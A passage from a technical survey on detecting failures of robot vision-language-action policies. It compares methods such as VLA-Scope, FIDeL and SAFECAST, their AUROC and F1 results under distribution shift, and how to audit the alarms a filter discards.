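In practice, the detector exceeded the theoretical limit on missed errors, missing 13.9% with settings meant to keep misses below 5%. Farid and colleagues attribute this mainly to their definition of a harmful error. They had set p to 5%, but the best match with the human labels came at about 35%. They suggest using a small labelled dataset to choose p, so this method also benefits from some human judgment.

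### The information each method needs

The performance-bound detector from the mug and drone experiments waits for the policy to perform badly. The methods here try to judge an anomaly sooner, and each needs something else in exchange:

| Method | Information needed beforehand | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | Labelled successes and failures for each type of change | Those that begin with ordinary movements |
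| FIDeL | Demonstrations, a task description and a vision-language model | Steps carried out in the wrong order |
| InFeR | Demonstrations with actions, and permission to retrain the policy | Those caused by something the demonstrator never had to react to |
| Cost comparison | Forecasts and a formula for the cost | Those caused by something the sensors or the formula leave out |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that no single signal proves a task will fail. FIPER combines two signals without using any of the information in the table, but neither signal measures consequences.

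Labelled failures give the most direct information about consequences, but they are hard to collect on real robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) had at most 11 failures of one real-robot task and 14 of another to learn from. On the first task, a monitor chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its AUROC was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.00).

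The small number of runs doesn't seem to be the only problem. With equally few simulated runs of OpenVLA, one type of monitor still had a median AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00, but it reached only 0.70 and 0.60 on the two real tasks. The operator also stopped failing attempts early, which left only about two seconds of recorded failure in each.

### Filters also make mistakes under shift

The main objection to filtering anomalies by their consequences is that the filter may also fail under distribution shift. Darkness, for example, can trigger the anomaly detector while also hiding a broken glass from the vision-language model. The filter would then discard an alarm that was needed.

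In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a small classifier on OpenVLA's latent representation to recognise the steps just before a failure. In the training runs, a black rectangle covered part of the image. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed runs with the same kind of obstruction, but only 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead.

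Even the higher figure is optimistic, because the fitting and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The classifier also raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run on unaltered images, even though the researchers had set its threshold using those runs.

Mahato and Ren reply that an AUROC of 0.689 is still above chance, so the classifier responds to more than the black rectangle. They add that it may be responding to poor image quality or task progress, and they don't claim it is ready for use. They call for tests on new starting positions, with thresholds set on separate data.

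The same paper also reports that changing the image's colours caused no failures in 100 runs. This result needs checking before anyone uses it as an example of a harmless anomaly, because the same policy failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered colours. It would be surprising if a colour shift had prevented all of those failures.

One response to the objection is to include shifts when fitting the filter. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), which again studies vision-language-action models, builds on SAFE, a method that learns from labelled runs to estimate the risk of failure from a policy's latent representation. *SAFECAST* adds runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, both to train the risk score and to set its thresholds.

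The added runs improved detection in simulation and on a real arm, but they did not always make the detector better than simply calling every run a failure. With one policy on the real arm, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another policy, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, moving above the 0.77 that the same rule would have scored.

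Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike the ones they added. The same limit applies to VLA-Scope. Zhu and colleagues tested it on new tasks, but all seven types of change appeared in training. VLA-Scope would have to assign a new type, such as water on the lens, to one of those seven categories and estimate the risk from that category's failure rate.

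Engineers can estimate how many real failures a filter discards in deployment if they keep the discarded alarms. Suppose a filter discards 1,000 alarms in a month and an expert reviews a random 100 of them. If three are real failures, the filter has probably discarded about 30 real failures in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 85. The review should cover recent alarms and continue while the robot is in use, because a filter that was reliable last month may not be reliable after the lighting changes.
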